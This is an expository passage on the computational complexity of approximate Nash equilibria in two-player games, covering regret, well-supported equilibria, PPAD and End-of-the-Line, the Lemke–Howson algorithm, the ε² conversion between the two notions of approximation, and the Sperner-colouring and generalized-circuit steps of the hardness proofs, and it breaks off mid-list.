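# Computing Approximate Nash Equilibria in Two-Player Games: How the Allowed Error Affects the Difficulty

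## Two-player games, approximate equilibria and the class PPAD

A Nash equilibrium is a choice of strategy for every player such that no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. John Nash proved around 1950 that every finite game has one, provided the players may randomize. His proof uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem (any continuous map from a solid cube to itself leaves at least one point unmoved), and it gives no quick way to find the equilibrium. Nobody has since found a fast general method, even for two players.

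Economists use equilibria to predict what people will do, and the lack of an efficient method for finding them casts doubt on those predictions. As Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou (2009) write in *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium*, "if your laptop can't find it, then, probably, neither can the market." One response is to accept an approximate equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player could gain more than some small amount ε by switching strategy alone. How much this helps depends on ε. According to *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games* (2026), the problem is PPAD-complete when ε shrinks like one over a power of the game's size, and it has a quasi-polynomial-time algorithm when ε is a constant.

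### Games, mixed strategies and regret

In a bimatrix game, two players each choose one of n actions at the same time. If the row player picks action i and the column player picks action j, the row player receives $A_{ij}$ and the column player receives $B_{ij}$, where A and B are n × n payoff matrices. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's actions. If the row player uses the distribution x and the column player independently uses y, the row player's expected payoff is the sum of $x_i A_{ij} y_j$ over all i and j.

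Now hold y fixed. Each row i has its own expected payoff against y, which we can write as $u_i$, and the best row has payoff u. The row player's regret is u minus the payoff that x actually earns, or in other words the most the player could gain by switching. von Stengel (2021), in *Finding Nash Equilibria of Two-Player Games*, uses a small rearrangement that makes this quantity easy to read:

$$\text{regret} \;=\; u - \sum_i x_i u_i \;=\; \sum_i x_i\,(u - u_i).$$

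The right-hand side is the average amount by which each action falls short of the best one, weighted by the player's own probabilities. No term is negative, so regret is zero exactly when every action played with positive probability is a best response. A Nash equilibrium is a pair (x, y) in which both regrets are zero, and anyone can check a proposed pair by computing n expected payoffs for each player.

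Finding an equilibrium is also easy in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, because linear programming can do it in polynomial time. A linear program finds the strategy that guarantees a player the most against the opponent's best reply, and two such strategies, one for each player, form an equilibrium. It follows that the equilibria of a zero-sum game form a convex set and all give a player the same payoff. General games can lack both properties. Roughgarden (2017), in *Barbados Lectures on Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics*, illustrates this with two friends choosing a restaurant. Alice gets 2 if they both go to the Italian place and 1 if they both go to the Thai place, Bob's preferences are the reverse, and both get 0 if they end up apart. Meeting at either restaurant is an equilibrium. In a third equilibrium, each goes to their own favorite with probability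 2/3. They then eat apart five times in nine and expect only 2/3 each, which is less than the 1 either would get by agreeing to meet at the other's favorite.

### Allowing an error

An ε-approximate equilibrium is a pair of mixed strategies in which each player's regret is at most ε. In an ε-well-supported equilibrium, every action that a player uses with positive probability must have an expected payoff within ε of that player's best action. In the formula above, the first condition bounds the average shortfall and the second bounds the shortfall of every action used, so any ε-well-supported equilibrium is also ε-approximate. The converse is false, but an approximate equilibrium with error on the order of ε² can be converted into an ε-well-supported one.

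Neither definition means anything until someone fixes the scale of the payoffs. Rewrite a game's payoffs in cents instead of dollars and every regret grows a hundredfold, although the players face exactly the same choice. Chen, Deng and Teng (2007), in *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria*, therefore assume that all payoffs lie between 0 and 1. This costs no generality, since subtracting a player's smallest payoff and dividing by the range leaves the exact equilibria where they were. After that, ε is a fraction of the distance between the worst and the best payoff in the tables, and ε = 1 is trivial because every pair of strategies qualifies. (Roughgarden lets payoffs run from −1 to 1, so an error of ε on his scale is ε/2 on this one.)

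Matching pennies illustrates how the two notions differ. Each player shows heads or tails. The matcher gets 1 if the coins match, the mismatcher gets 1 if they don't, and the other player gets 0. In the only exact equilibrium, both players choose heads with probability 0.5. Suppose instead that both choose heads with probability 0.6.

| | Heads pays | Tails pays | Expected payoff | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
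| Matcher | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.52 | 0.08 |
| Mismatcher | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.12 |

The matcher's expected payoff is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, and the mismatcher's is 0.48. The mismatcher has the larger regret, 0.12, because it puts probability 0.6 on its worse action, while the matcher puts only 0.4 on its own. The pair of strategies is therefore a 0.12-approximate equilibrium. It is only 0.2-well-supported, because both players put positive probability on an action whose expected payoff is 0.2 lower than that of their other action.

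An approximate equilibrium in either sense limits a player's incentive to deviate, but it need not lie near an exact equilibrium, as Daskalakis and colleagues point out. Suppose one of a player's two actions always gives a payoff of 0.01 and the other always gives 0. The player chooses the first action with certainty in every exact equilibrium, yet always choosing the second gives a regret of only 0.01.

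### Running times

Computer scientists measure an algorithm's time by how the number of steps grows with the size of the input. Polynomial time means at most n raised to some fixed power. Exponential time means something like $2^n$. Between them lies quasi-polynomial time, where the exponent is itself a power of log n, as in $n^{\log n}$. With logarithms to base 2, the difference looks like this:

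| Number of steps | n = 1,024 | n = 2,048 |
|---|---|---|
| $n^3$ | about $10^9$ | about $9 \times 10^9$ |
| $n^{\log n}$ | about $10^{30}$ | about $3 \times 10^{36}$ |
| $2^n$ | about $10^{308}$ | about $10^{616}$ |

At a billion steps per second, the first entry takes a second and the quasi-polynomial entry in the middle row takes some 40 trillion years, so quasi-polynomial time is impractical at this size. It still grows much more slowly than exponential time. Doubling n multiplies the middle row by about two million, but it squares the bottom row.

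The running time for computing approximate equilibria depends on both n and ε. A polynomial-time approximation scheme (PTAS) runs in polynomial time for each fixed ε, but its exponent may grow without bound as ε shrinks. For example, an algorithm taking $n^{1/\varepsilon}$ steps qualifies, even though it needs $n^{100}$ steps at ε = 0.01. A fully polynomial-time approximation scheme (FPTAS) must run in time polynomial in both n and 1/ε, such as $(n/\varepsilon)^3$ steps.

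The obvious way to find an exact equilibrium of a two-player game is to guess which actions each player uses with positive probability, which turns the equilibrium conditions into a linear program. This takes exponential time, because there are about $4^n$ possible guesses when each player has $n$ actions. Von Stengel reports that testing the corners of certain polytopes instead reduces this to about $2.6^n$. Chen and colleagues note that a solution of the linear program consists of fractions with short descriptions, so a two-player game with rational payoffs always has an equilibrium that a computer can write down exactly, whereas some three-player games have only irrational equilibria.

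### Why NP-completeness does not fit

The usual way to argue that a problem has no fast algorithm is to prove it NP-complete. A problem belongs to NP if a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. The standard example is satisfiability, the problem of finding variable values that make a given logical formula true or reporting that none exist. A reduction from satisfiability to another problem shows that the other problem is at least as hard. It consists of two fast procedures. The first turns any formula into an instance of the other problem, and the second turns a solution of that instance into an answer about the formula.

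Nimrod Megiddo and Christos Papadimitriou saw a problem with using this strategy for equilibria, and Roughgarden retells their argument. Suppose a reduction from satisfiability to two-player equilibrium existed. Given an unsatisfiable formula, the first procedure would produce a game, which has an equilibrium by Nash's theorem. Given that equilibrium, the second procedure would have to answer "no". The equilibrium would then be a short proof that the formula is unsatisfiable, because anyone could rebuild the game, check the equilibrium and run the second procedure to get the "no". Every unsatisfiable formula would have such a proof, so NP would equal co-NP, which most complexity theorists believe is false.

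Computing an equilibrium is very probably not NP-complete, but it may still be hard. Much of the difficulty of NP-complete problems seems to come from the possibility that no solution exists, whereas Nash's theorem guarantees that an equilibrium exists. The difficulty returns when the equilibrium must meet extra requirements. For example, finding an equilibrium that maximizes the players' total payoff is typically NP-complete, according to Daskalakis and colleagues.

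Megiddo and Papadimitriou gave the name TFNP to the NP search problems that always have a solution. This class does not appear to have a hardest problem, so we cannot expect to show that equilibrium computation is one. Its members have solutions for unrelated reasons. For example, number theory guarantees that a whole number has a factorization, while topology guarantees that a game has an equilibrium. Papadimitriou therefore sorted the problems by the kind of argument that guarantees a solution, which for equilibria is an argument about following a path.

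### End-of-the-Line and PPAD

End-of-the-Line is a search problem on a directed graph whose vertices are the $2^k$ strings of k bits. Two small circuits describe the graph, so its edges are not listed explicitly. Given a vertex, the circuit S outputs a candidate for the next vertex and the circuit P outputs a candidate for the previous one. The graph has an edge from v to w when S(v) = w and P(w) = v. Each vertex therefore has at most one incoming edge and at most one outgoing edge, so the graph consists of paths, cycles and isolated vertices. The all-zeros string has an outgoing edge and no incoming edge, which makes it the start of a path. The problem is to find another end of a path, either a vertex where a path stops or a vertex where a different path starts.

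With k = 3 there are eight vertices, and the circuits might describe this graph:

- a path 000 → 101 → 011 → 110
- a second path 010 → 111
- a cycle in which 001 leads to 100 and 100 leads back to 001

The correct answers are 110, 010 and 111. Vertex 110 is the end of the path that starts at 000, and 010 and 111 are the two ends of a separate path. Neither vertex of the cycle is a correct answer.

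A solution always exists. A walk that starts at 000 and follows the edges can never return to a vertex it has visited, since that vertex would then have two incoming edges (or, in the case of 000, one where there should be none). The graph is finite, so the walk must stop, and the vertex where it stops is a solution. Following the walk is therefore an algorithm, but it can be extremely slow, because the path may run through nearly all $2^k$ vertices even though the circuits that describe it are small. At k = 100 that would be about $10^{30}$ steps.

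PPAD, short for "polynomial parity argument, directed", is the class of search problems that reduce in polynomial time to End-of-the-Line. A problem is PPAD-complete if it is in PPAD and every problem in PPAD reduces to it in polynomial time, so End-of-the-Line is PPAD-complete by definition. A polynomial-time algorithm for one PPAD-complete problem would give polynomial-time algorithms for every problem in PPAD, including computing approximate Brouwer fixed points.

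PPAD-completeness is weaker evidence of difficulty than NP-completeness. *A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria* (2011) explains that if P equals NP, every problem in PPAD is easy. PPAD could be easy even if P and NP differ. However, an algorithm that can only query the circuits S and P, without looking inside them, provably needs exponentially many queries in the worst case. Roughgarden also cites several results that derive the hardness of PPAD from sufficiently strong cryptographic assumptions.

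### The Lemke–Howson path

Papadimitriou modeled PPAD partly on an algorithm that Carlton Lemke and J. T. Howson published in 1964 for finding an equilibrium of a two-player game. The algorithm gives every action of both players its own label. A player's mixed strategy has the labels of that player's unused actions and of the opponent's actions that are best responses to it. A pair of strategies is an equilibrium exactly when together they have every label, because a missing label would belong to an action that a player uses even though it is not a best response.

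In matching pennies, let labels 1 and 2 stand for the matcher's heads and tails, and labels 3 and 4 for the mismatcher's. The algorithm starts at an artificial point where neither player has a strategy yet. All actions are unused there, so all four labels are present, but the point is not an equilibrium. The algorithm then drops one label, say 1, and moves as follows.

| Matcher | Labels | Mismatcher | Labels | Label on both sides |
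|---|---|---|---|---|
| no strategy yet | 1, 2 | no strategy yet | 3, 4 | none |
| heads | 2, 4 | no strategy yet | 3, 4 | 4 |
| heads | 2, 4 | tails | 2, 3 | 2 |
| half and half | 3, 4 | tails | 2, 3 | 3 |
| half and half | 3, 4 | half and half | 1, 2 | none |

At each step, one label appears on both sides. One player has just picked it up, so the other can drop it and moves until a new label appears. In the fourth row, for example, the matcher shifts probability from heads to tails until the two are equally likely, because beyond that point tails is no longer the mismatcher's best reply. The run ends when the missing label 1 reappears.

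Apart from the two ends, every point on the path has exactly one duplicate label and hence exactly two possible moves, one for each player who could drop it. One move leads back to the previous point, so the algorithm must take the other. By the same reasoning as in End-of-the-Line, the path can neither loop nor return to its start, and it must end at a real equilibrium. This assumes a nondegenerate game, one in which no mixed strategy has more best responses than it has actions in use; a refinement of the step rule handles degenerate games. Since each path has two ends, and the ends of all such paths are the artificial point and the equilibria, a nondegenerate game has an odd number of equilibria (three in the restaurant game).

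In the reduction to End-of-the-Line, the vertices are the pairs of strategies that the algorithm could visit with label 1 missing. The known starting point is the artificial pair, and a short calculation gives the neighbors of any pair. Each edge also needs a direction, which a computer must be able to work out at a vertex without knowing how the path got there. The sign of a determinant gives this direction, and von Stengel gives a full proof. Finding an exact equilibrium of a two-player game is therefore in PPAD, and so is finding an approximate one, since an exact equilibrium has regret zero.

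The Lemke–Howson algorithm appears to be efficient in practice, but Rahul Savani and Bernhard von Stengel constructed games on which it takes exponentially many steps. *Equilibrium Numbers in Non-Square Bimatrix Games* (2026) notes that they later found games on which the method of guessing which actions the players use is also inefficient.

Following the path also seems to be the wrong way to look for a shortcut because it solves an apparently much harder problem than End-of-the-Line. End-of-the-Line accepts any other end, whereas following the path finds the end of the particular path that starts at the all-zeros string. This is apparently harder because it is easy to check that a vertex is the end of some path, but not that it is the end of this one. *The Complexity of the Homotopy Method, Equilibrium Selection, and Lemke-Howson Solutions* (2010) proves that finding the end of this particular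 path is complete for PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. The same holds for finding any of the equilibria that the Lemke–Howson algorithm would return.

A faster algorithm would therefore have to reach some equilibrium without following those paths. Savani and von Stengel's games do not rule this out, because they only show that particular methods are slow. Evidence that no fast algorithm exists has to come from a reduction in the opposite direction, from an arbitrary End-of-the-Line instance to a two-player game.

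## Two meanings of approximate, and why one costs the square of the other

A reduction from End-of-the-Line must recover the end of a path from whatever equilibrium an algorithm returns, so if that equilibrium is only approximate, the kind of approximation matters. Most algorithms guarantee small regret, which Daskalakis and colleagues call the "arguably more natural" notion. But their hardness proof, like the later one by Chen and colleagues, uses well-supported equilibria and then converts the result to one about regret. The conversion squares the error, so if ε-well-supported equilibria are hard to find, it follows only that equilibria with regret of about ε² are hard to find.

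### Wrong by ε, at a cost of ε²

Every ε-well-supported equilibrium is ε-approximate, because regret is the probability-weighted average of the actions' shortfalls, the amounts by which they pay less than the best action. The converse fails because an action with a large shortfall adds little to regret if it is rarely played. Suppose the row player's top action pays 0.5 and the bottom action pays 0.4, whatever the opponent does. A player who chooses bottom with probability 0.1 has a regret of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The strategy is 0.01-approximate, but it is not well-supported for any error below 0.1. In general, an action that pays ε less than the best and is played with probability ε adds only ε² to regret. The ε² deviation gap is this difference between an error of order ε in the player's probabilities and a gain of only ε² from the best deviation.

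The same regret of 0.01 can come about in other ways.

| Shortfall of the bad action | Its probability | Regret | Error if the player keeps it | Probability to move if the player drops it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 |

The top row shows that the two definitions can differ by much more than a square, since a regret of 0.01 is compatible with an action whose payoff is 1 below the best. That case is easy to repair because dropping the action moves only 0.01 of probability, which barely changes the opponent's payoffs. In the bottom row, the action is nearly as good as the best one and can stay. The middle row is the hardest to repair because keeping the action and dropping it both cause a disturbance of about 0.1, the square root of the regret.

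### The conversion, step by step

Chen and colleagues prove that a polynomial-time algorithm can turn any ε²/8-approximate equilibrium of a two-player game into an ε-well-supported one. Each player drops every action that earns at least ε/2 less than the best action against the opponent's original strategy, then scales up the remaining probabilities until they sum to 1.

1. Let p be the total probability that the row player puts on the rows to be dropped. Those rows alone contribute at least p × ε/2 to the regret, and the regret is at most ε²/8. So p is at most ε/4. The same holds for the column player.
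2. The payoffs of the rows depend only on the column player's strategy, and the column player has moved at most ε/4 of probability from some columns to others. Since payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the expected payoff of each row changes by at most ε/4.
3. The difference between two rows' payoffs therefore changes by at most ε/2, because at worst one rises by ε/4 while the other falls by ε/4.
4. Every surviving row was less than ε/2 below the best row beforehand, so it is now less than ε below any other row. The same argument covers the columns.

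The best row has a shortfall of zero, so at least one row always remains. A row the player dropped may become attractive once the opponent's strategy has changed, but this does no harm because the well-supported condition restricts only the actions in use.

Suppose the matcher in matching pennies has a third action, keeping the coin in a pocket, which pays the matcher 0 and pays the mismatcher 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The mismatcher plays heads and tails with probability 0.5 each, while the matcher plays them with probability 0.495 each and the pocket with probability 0.01. Heads then pays the mismatcher 0.505 and tails pays 0.495, so both players have a regret of 0.005. This is a 0.005-approximate equilibrium but only a 0.5-well-supported one, because the pocket pays the matcher 0.5 less than showing the coin. With ε = 0.2, the allowed regret ε²/8 is exactly 0.005 and the threshold ε/2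 is 0.1. The matcher therefore drops the pocket, the mismatcher keeps both actions, and after rescaling both play heads and tails with equal probability. This is an exact equilibrium, although the guarantee only limits the error to 0.2.

The 8 comes from balancing two errors. If the regret is δ and players drop actions with a shortfall of s or more, each player removes at most δ/s of probability, and the remaining actions are within s + 2δ/s of the best. Raising s increases the first term and decreases the second. The sum is smallest at s = √(2δ), where it equals √(8δ). Setting this equal to ε gives δ = ε²/8, the best bound this argument can give.

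An earlier paper by the same three authors, *Computing Nash Equilibria*, required a regret of at most ε²/(8n). The factor of n comes from bounding the probability of each bad action separately and adding the n bounds. The later proof bounds the total probability of all bad actions directly, so with n = 1,000 and ε = 0.1 it allows a regret of 0.00125 instead of 0.00000125.

The number of players matters more, because each of the r players faces r − 1 opponents who all shift a little probability, and the shifts add up. *Playing Anonymous Games using Simple Strategies* (2016) gives a conversion that starts from a regret of ε²/(4r), which for two players is again ε²/8. Daskalakis and colleagues also have a version for any number of players. For two players, it turns a regret of δ into a well-supported error of √δ(√δ + 5), which has the same square-root dependence but a worse constant.

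### Why hardness proofs use well-supported equilibria

Hardness proofs build games from gadgets, small pieces whose equilibria each carry out one step of a computation. In one such gadget, a player chooses between "yes" and "no", and the output is the probability of "yes". If, under some condition, the payoff from "yes" exceeds the payoff from "no" by g, then in an ε-well-supported equilibrium with ε < g the player never chooses "no", and the output is exactly 1. If the equilibrium only limits the player's regret to δ, the player may choose "no" with probability up to δ/g, so the output may be off by that much. When both g and the tolerable output error are of size ε, the regret has to be as small as ε².

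Regret also adds up over the player's whole strategy. If a player spreads probability evenly over a thousand gadgets, each gadget gets a thousandth of it, and the worst choice in one gadget raises the player's regret by at most 0.001. A bound on total regret therefore barely constrains play in any particular gadget. The well-supported condition compares actions in pairs, and Chen and colleagues point out that this lets them prove properties of the game one small part at a time.

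Reductions that add players have the same difficulty. *Playing Anonymous Games using Simple Strategies* studies games in which a player's payoff depends only on their own strategy and how many others choose each strategy. One of its reductions adds dummy players who are supposed to always choose strategy 1. They do so in a well-supported equilibrium, but in an ε-approximate one each dummy may put probability ε on other strategies. With 1,000 dummies and ε = 0.01, an average of ten could deviate, and the real players would be responding to the wrong number of players choosing each strategy.

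The conversion extends hardness results for well-supported equilibria to approximate equilibria. If a fast algorithm could find ε²/8-approximate equilibria, running it and then the conversion would find ε-well-supported equilibria fast. So if ε-well-supported equilibria are hard to find, ε²/8-approximate equilibria are too. This argument does not rule out a fast algorithm for a regret between ε²/8 and ε.

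### Where the square does no harm, and where it does

Squaring the error hardly matters when the error shrinks like one over a power of n. Hardness of the well-supported problem at error $n^{-c}$ becomes hardness for regret at $n^{-2c}/8$, which is still one over a power of n. Padding can even restore the old exponent. If we add actions whose payoffs are too low to attract much probability, until each player has N = n² actions, then an error of $n^{-2c}$ equals $N^{-c}$. Chen, Cheng and Tang (2015), in *Well-Supported versus Approximate Nash Equilibria*, give this as the reason why the early hardness proofs, whose errors were exponentially or polynomially small, could use whichever notion was easier to control.

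Padding does not help when the error is constant, because a constant does not change with the size of the game. If finding 0.1-well-supported equilibria is hard, the conversion shows hardness only for a regret of 0.00125. Even if finding well-supported equilibria were hard for every error below 1, the conversion would cover only regrets below 1/8. This is enough for a proof that needs hardness only for some positive constant. Aviad Rubinstein's *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria* (2016) uses a conversion with the same square-root loss at constant error, on games with many players.

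A PTAS for either notion also gives a PTAS for the other, because ε²/8 is fixed whenever ε is. But the running times can differ greatly. An algorithm that finds a strategy profile with regret δ in $n^{1/\delta}$ steps would need $n^{800}$ steps to produce a 0.1-well-supported equilibrium this way.

The conversion also doesn't help at the constants that polynomial-time algorithms can currently reach. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players*, give the best such regret for two players as about 0.30954. This converts to a well-supported error of about 1.57, which is worse than the trivial 1. Deligkas, Fasoulakis and Markakis (2022), in *A Polynomial-Time Algorithm for 1/2-Well-Supported Nash Equilibria in Bimatrix Games*, reach a well-supported error of 1/2, down from an earlier 2/3, by solving zero-sum games derived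 from the two payoff matrices. Reaching 1/2 through the conversion would require an algorithm for regret 1/32, about a tenth of the best available.

The squared error also keeps tight lower bounds on running time from carrying over from well-supported equilibria to regret. The standard algorithm for constant errors takes $n^{O(\log n/\varepsilon^2)}$ steps, where the 1/ε² comes separately from the number of samples needed to estimate an average. Suppose someone proved a matching lower bound for well-supported equilibria. The conversion sets δ = ε²/8, which turns (log n)/ε² into (log n)/(8δ). The exponent in the lower bound for regret would then grow only like 1/δ, while the exponent in the algorithm's running time grows like 1/δ².

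*The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games* gets the full 1/ε² by avoiding well-supported equilibria. Its reduction starts from the problem of finding two vectors of m numbers, where a solution's error is the gain from changing a coordinate, averaged over all coordinates. A regret of ε in the game translates into an error proportional to ε in that problem, with no square root. A few coordinates may be badly wrong, as long as the average error is small.

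### Is the loss necessary?

The game with top and bottom shows that a profile with a regret of ε² can still be wrong at scale ε. It is harder to determine whether repairing such a profile must involve a quadratic loss, and harder still to determine whether the two search problems differ in difficulty.

A single round of dropping and rescaling can turn a regret of ε² into a well-supported error proportional to ε. Suppose the row player again chooses bottom with probability 0.1, at a regret of 0.01. The column player's left action always pays 0.5, and the right action pays 0.45 against top and 0.95 against bottom. Right then earns 0.9 × 0.45 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.5, the same as left, so the column player can play half and half with no regret. If the row player keeps bottom, the well-supported error is 0.1. If the row player drops it, right pays 0.45 while left still pays 0.5, so the error is 0.05.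 The same construction with a smaller ε in place of 0.1 gives a regret of ε² and an error of at least ε/2 after one round, whatever threshold is used for dropping actions.

In this game a second round is enough, because the column player drops right and (top, left) is an exact equilibrium. In other games the column player's change could leave the row player with poor replies again, and so on. Chen, Cheng and Tang wrote in 2015 that nobody knew a procedure with a better guarantee, but they did not prove that none exists. An unconditional proof that every polynomial-time procedure loses a square would be a breakthrough, because it would also show that PPAD-complete problems have no polynomial-time algorithm. If they had one, a procedure could ignore the profile it received and compute an exact equilibrium from scratch, with no loss.

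Chen, Cheng and Tang avoid the quadratic loss by changing the game. They replace each player with a group whose members vote, and everyone's payoff depends on the majority choices of the other groups. If an action is clearly bad, each member uses it with a fairly small probability, and the probability that it wins the vote falls exponentially with the size of the group, so dropping it barely changes anyone's payoff. With a actions per player, an ε-approximate equilibrium of the enlarged game gives a 4aε-well-supported equilibrium of the original, so the loss is linear in ε. For 1,000 players with two actions each and ε = 0.01, each group has 96 members. This method does not help with two-player games, because the new game has many players and the factor 4a would grow with the number of actions.

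There is evidence that the square is not inherent to the problems when ε is small. The sampling argument behind the $n^{O(\log n/\varepsilon^2)}$ algorithm also works for well-supported equilibria, because sampling from an exact equilibrium picks only actions that were best responses and changes their payoffs only slightly. So finding an ε-well-supported equilibrium takes at most about that long. Under the conjectures that *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games* assumes, finding an ε-approximate one requires nearly that long, for errors that tend to zero more slowly than $1/\sqrt{n}$. The two problems then have nearly the same exponent at the same ε. Using the conversion would require first finding an equilibrium with regret ε²/8, which puts 1/ε⁴ in the exponent.

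The two notions differ in difficulty at large constant errors, at least in games with many players. In a graphical game, each player's payoff depends only on a few neighbors. If every player has two actions and plays each with probability 1/2, each earns at least half of what the better action pays, so regret is at most 1/2 and no computation is needed to find such a profile. Deng and colleagues report results by other researchers showing that any regret below 1/2 is PPAD-hard to achieve in these games, and that well-supported equilibria are PPAD-hard to find at every constant error below 1. At an error of 0.7, for example, only the well-supported version is hard.

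In two-player games, the evidence that well-supported equilibria are harder to find concerns how many actions they need. *Polylogarithmic Supports are required for Approximate Well-Supported Nash Equilibria below 2/3* (2013) constructs games with payoffs of only 0 and 1 in which, for any fixed error below 2/3, the number of actions in every well-supported equilibrium grows at least as fast as the cube root of log n. A regret of 1/2 never requires more than two actions per player. Needing more actions slows an exhaustive search but does not rule out a faster algorithm. At an error of 0.4, a polynomial-time algorithm exists for regret, but the algorithm by Deligkas and colleagues for well-supported equilibria does not achieve an error that small. The hardness results for two players at constant error hold only for some small constant, so they do not settle whether the well-supported problem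 is harder at 0.4.

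## From following a path to solving an approximate circuit

Brouwer's fixed-point theorem connects equilibria, which are resting points, to End-of-the-Line, which asks for the end of a path. Nash turned any game into a continuous function whose fixed points are the game's equilibria. Daskalakis and colleagues went in the opposite direction, turning the paths of End-of-the-Line into a continuous function whose fixed points lie at the ends of the paths, then building a game whose players compute that function. The intermediate step between the function and the game is a network of arithmetic and logical gates, which has to work even though every gate may be slightly wrong.

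### Fixed points as places where all colours meet

Brouwer's theorem is about a continuum of points, but a computer needs a version with finitely many. Emanuel Sperner found one in 1928. In a one-dimensional example, each whole number from 0 to 100 is coloured red or blue, with 0 red and 100 blue. However the rest are coloured, some red number is next to a blue one. Now suppose a continuous function maps an interval to itself, and each point of a grid on the interval is coloured red if the function moves it right and blue if the function moves it left. The left end can only move right and the right end can only move left, so the ends have the required colours. Between a red point and a blue neighbour, the function changes from moving points right to moving them left, so it has a fixed point there.

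In d dimensions the same idea needs d + 1 colours. For three dimensions, Daskalakis and colleagues divide the unit cube into small cubelets, $2^b$ along each side, so that b bits per coordinate identify a cubelet. A circuit gives every cubelet one of four colours, and each colour stands for a direction in which the function moves the cubelet's centre:

$$\delta_1=(\alpha,0,0),\quad \delta_2=(0,\alpha,0),\quad \delta_3=(0,0,\alpha),\quad \delta_0=(-\alpha,-\alpha,-\alpha).$$

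The step α is $2^{-2b}$, far smaller than a cubelet. Colours 1, 2 and 3 each raise one coordinate, and colour 0 lowers all three. Cubelets on the faces x = 0, y = 0 and z = 0 have colours 1, 2 and 3, and those on the opposite faces have colour 0, so the function never moves a point out of the cube.

The function interpolates between the centres, and it can have a fixed point only where the nearby displacements average to zero. This requires all four colours. If colour 1 is missing, for example, nothing increases x, so colour 0, which decreases x, must have zero weight in the average, and then nothing offsets the displacements of colours 2 and 3. The discrete problem is therefore to find a panchromatic point, a corner where cubelets of all four colours meet. Sperner's lemma guarantees that one exists.

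In one dimension, bisection solves the problem quickly by repeatedly checking the middle point and keeping the half whose ends have different colours. For a million points, this takes about 20 steps. Bisection has no equivalent in higher dimensions. Chen and colleagues cite a 1989 proof by Michael Hirsch, Christos Papadimitriou and Stephen Vavasis that an algorithm that can only evaluate the function at chosen points needs exponentially many evaluations, even in two dimensions.

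### Drawing the paths in the grid

To show that the colouring problem is PPAD-hard, Daskalakis and colleagues draw the End-of-the-Line graph inside the cube. Nearly all of the interior has colour 0. Each path of the graph becomes a thin line of straight pieces parallel to the axes, surrounded by cubelets of colours 1, 2 and 3. These three colours meet along the middle of the line, and their cubelets separate it from colour 0. All four colours meet only where a line stops, because its tip also touches colour 0.

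The line has to pass through the right places without touching itself. Each vertex of the graph has two short dashes, each running just inside an edge of the cube, at a position given by the vertex's binary name. One stretch of line joins the vertex's two dashes, and if the graph has an edge from u to v, another stretch runs from the second dash of u to the first dash of v. Lines that would cross on a sheet of paper can pass over one another in three dimensions, and the construction keeps them far enough apart that their insulation never collides. (Chen and Deng later proved that the two-dimensional problem is PPAD-complete too.)

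The grid has exponentially many cubelets, but a small circuit can compute the colour of any one of them. The circuit uses the cubelet's coordinates to find which vertices' lines could pass through it, then runs the circuits S and P to check whether the corresponding edge exists.

The line from the all-zeros vertex also has a loose end, which must not count as a solution. The line therefore starts in the corner where the faces of colours 1, 2 and 3 meet. The insulation merges with the faces there, so colour 0 cannot reach the loose end.

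The eight-vertex graph from earlier has the path 000 → 101 → 011 → 110, the path 010 → 111 and a cycle through 001 and 100. In the cube, the long path becomes a line from the corner to a tip at 110. The short path becomes a separate line with tips at 010 and 111, and the cycle becomes a closed loop with no tips. The three panchromatic points correspond to the three correct answers, 110, 010 and 111.

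The insulation's orientation complicates the construction. Seen along the direction of travel, colours 1 and 2 always come in the same clockwise order, with colour 3 on the remaining side. The line's turns force colour 3 onto different sides for different vertices, and twisting the insulation to correct this would create a panchromatic point. Daskalakis and colleagues solve this by alternating the side between vertices whose names end in 0 and in 1, which works only if every edge connects a vertex ending in 0 with one ending in 1. The edge 101 → 011 breaks this rule. Replacing each vertex v by a pair v0 → v1 fixes this but adds one bit to each name. The example then has 16 vertices. The grid needs four more bits per coordinate than the vertex names have, so it is 256 cubelets wide and contains about 17 million cubelets.

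### Generalized circuits

The next step is to write the condition "this point does not move" as a set of equations that a game can enforce. An ordinary circuit computes outputs from inputs in a fixed order. Chen and colleagues define a generalized circuit, in which a gate's output may feed back into its own input through other gates. Such a circuit has no order of evaluation, so solving it means finding values that satisfy all gates at once.

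A generalized circuit has K nodes, each holding a number between 0 and 1/K. The upper limit is 1/K because the nodes will later share one player's total probability. Each node is the output of at most one gate, and there are nine types of gate.

| Gate | Required output, up to an error of ε |
|---|---|
| Constant | a fixed number between 0 and 1/K |
| Scaling | the input times a fixed number between 0 and 1 |
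| Copy | the input |
| Sum | the sum of two inputs, or 1/K if the sum exceeds that |
| Difference | one input minus another, or 0 if this is negative |
| Comparison | 1/K if input A is below input B by more than ε, 0 if it is above by more than ε, and anything otherwise |
| OR, AND, NOT | the logical result, with 1/K for true and 0 for false |

An ε-approximate solution gives every node a value between 0 and 1/K + ε that satisfies every gate. For example, if one gate sets x to 1/K − y and a copy gate sets y to x, the only exact solution is x = y = 1/(2K). Logic gates impose no constraint when an input is neither true nor false, so a NOT gate whose output returns to its input through a copy gate also has a solution, such as setting both nodes to 1/(2K). Every generalized circuit has an approximate solution for any error of the form $K^{-c}$. Chen and colleagues prove this by turning the circuit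 into a game and applying Nash's theorem.

Daskalakis and colleagues had already built a network of this kind, but directly out of players. Each player has two actions, and the probability of playing one of them serves as a node's value. Three of these values are the coordinates x, y and z of a point in the cube.

1. It reads off the first b bits of each coordinate, which identify the cubelet. With b = 3 and x = 0.7, it compares 0.7 with 1/2, records a 1 and subtracts 1/2. It compares the remaining 0.2 with 1/4 and records a 0, then compares it with 1/8 and records a 1. The bits 101 mean cubelet number 5, which runs from 0.625 to 0.75.
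2. It passes the bits through logic gates that imitate the colouring circuit. Errors do not build up here, because each logic gate returns a clean true or false whenever its inputs are clean.
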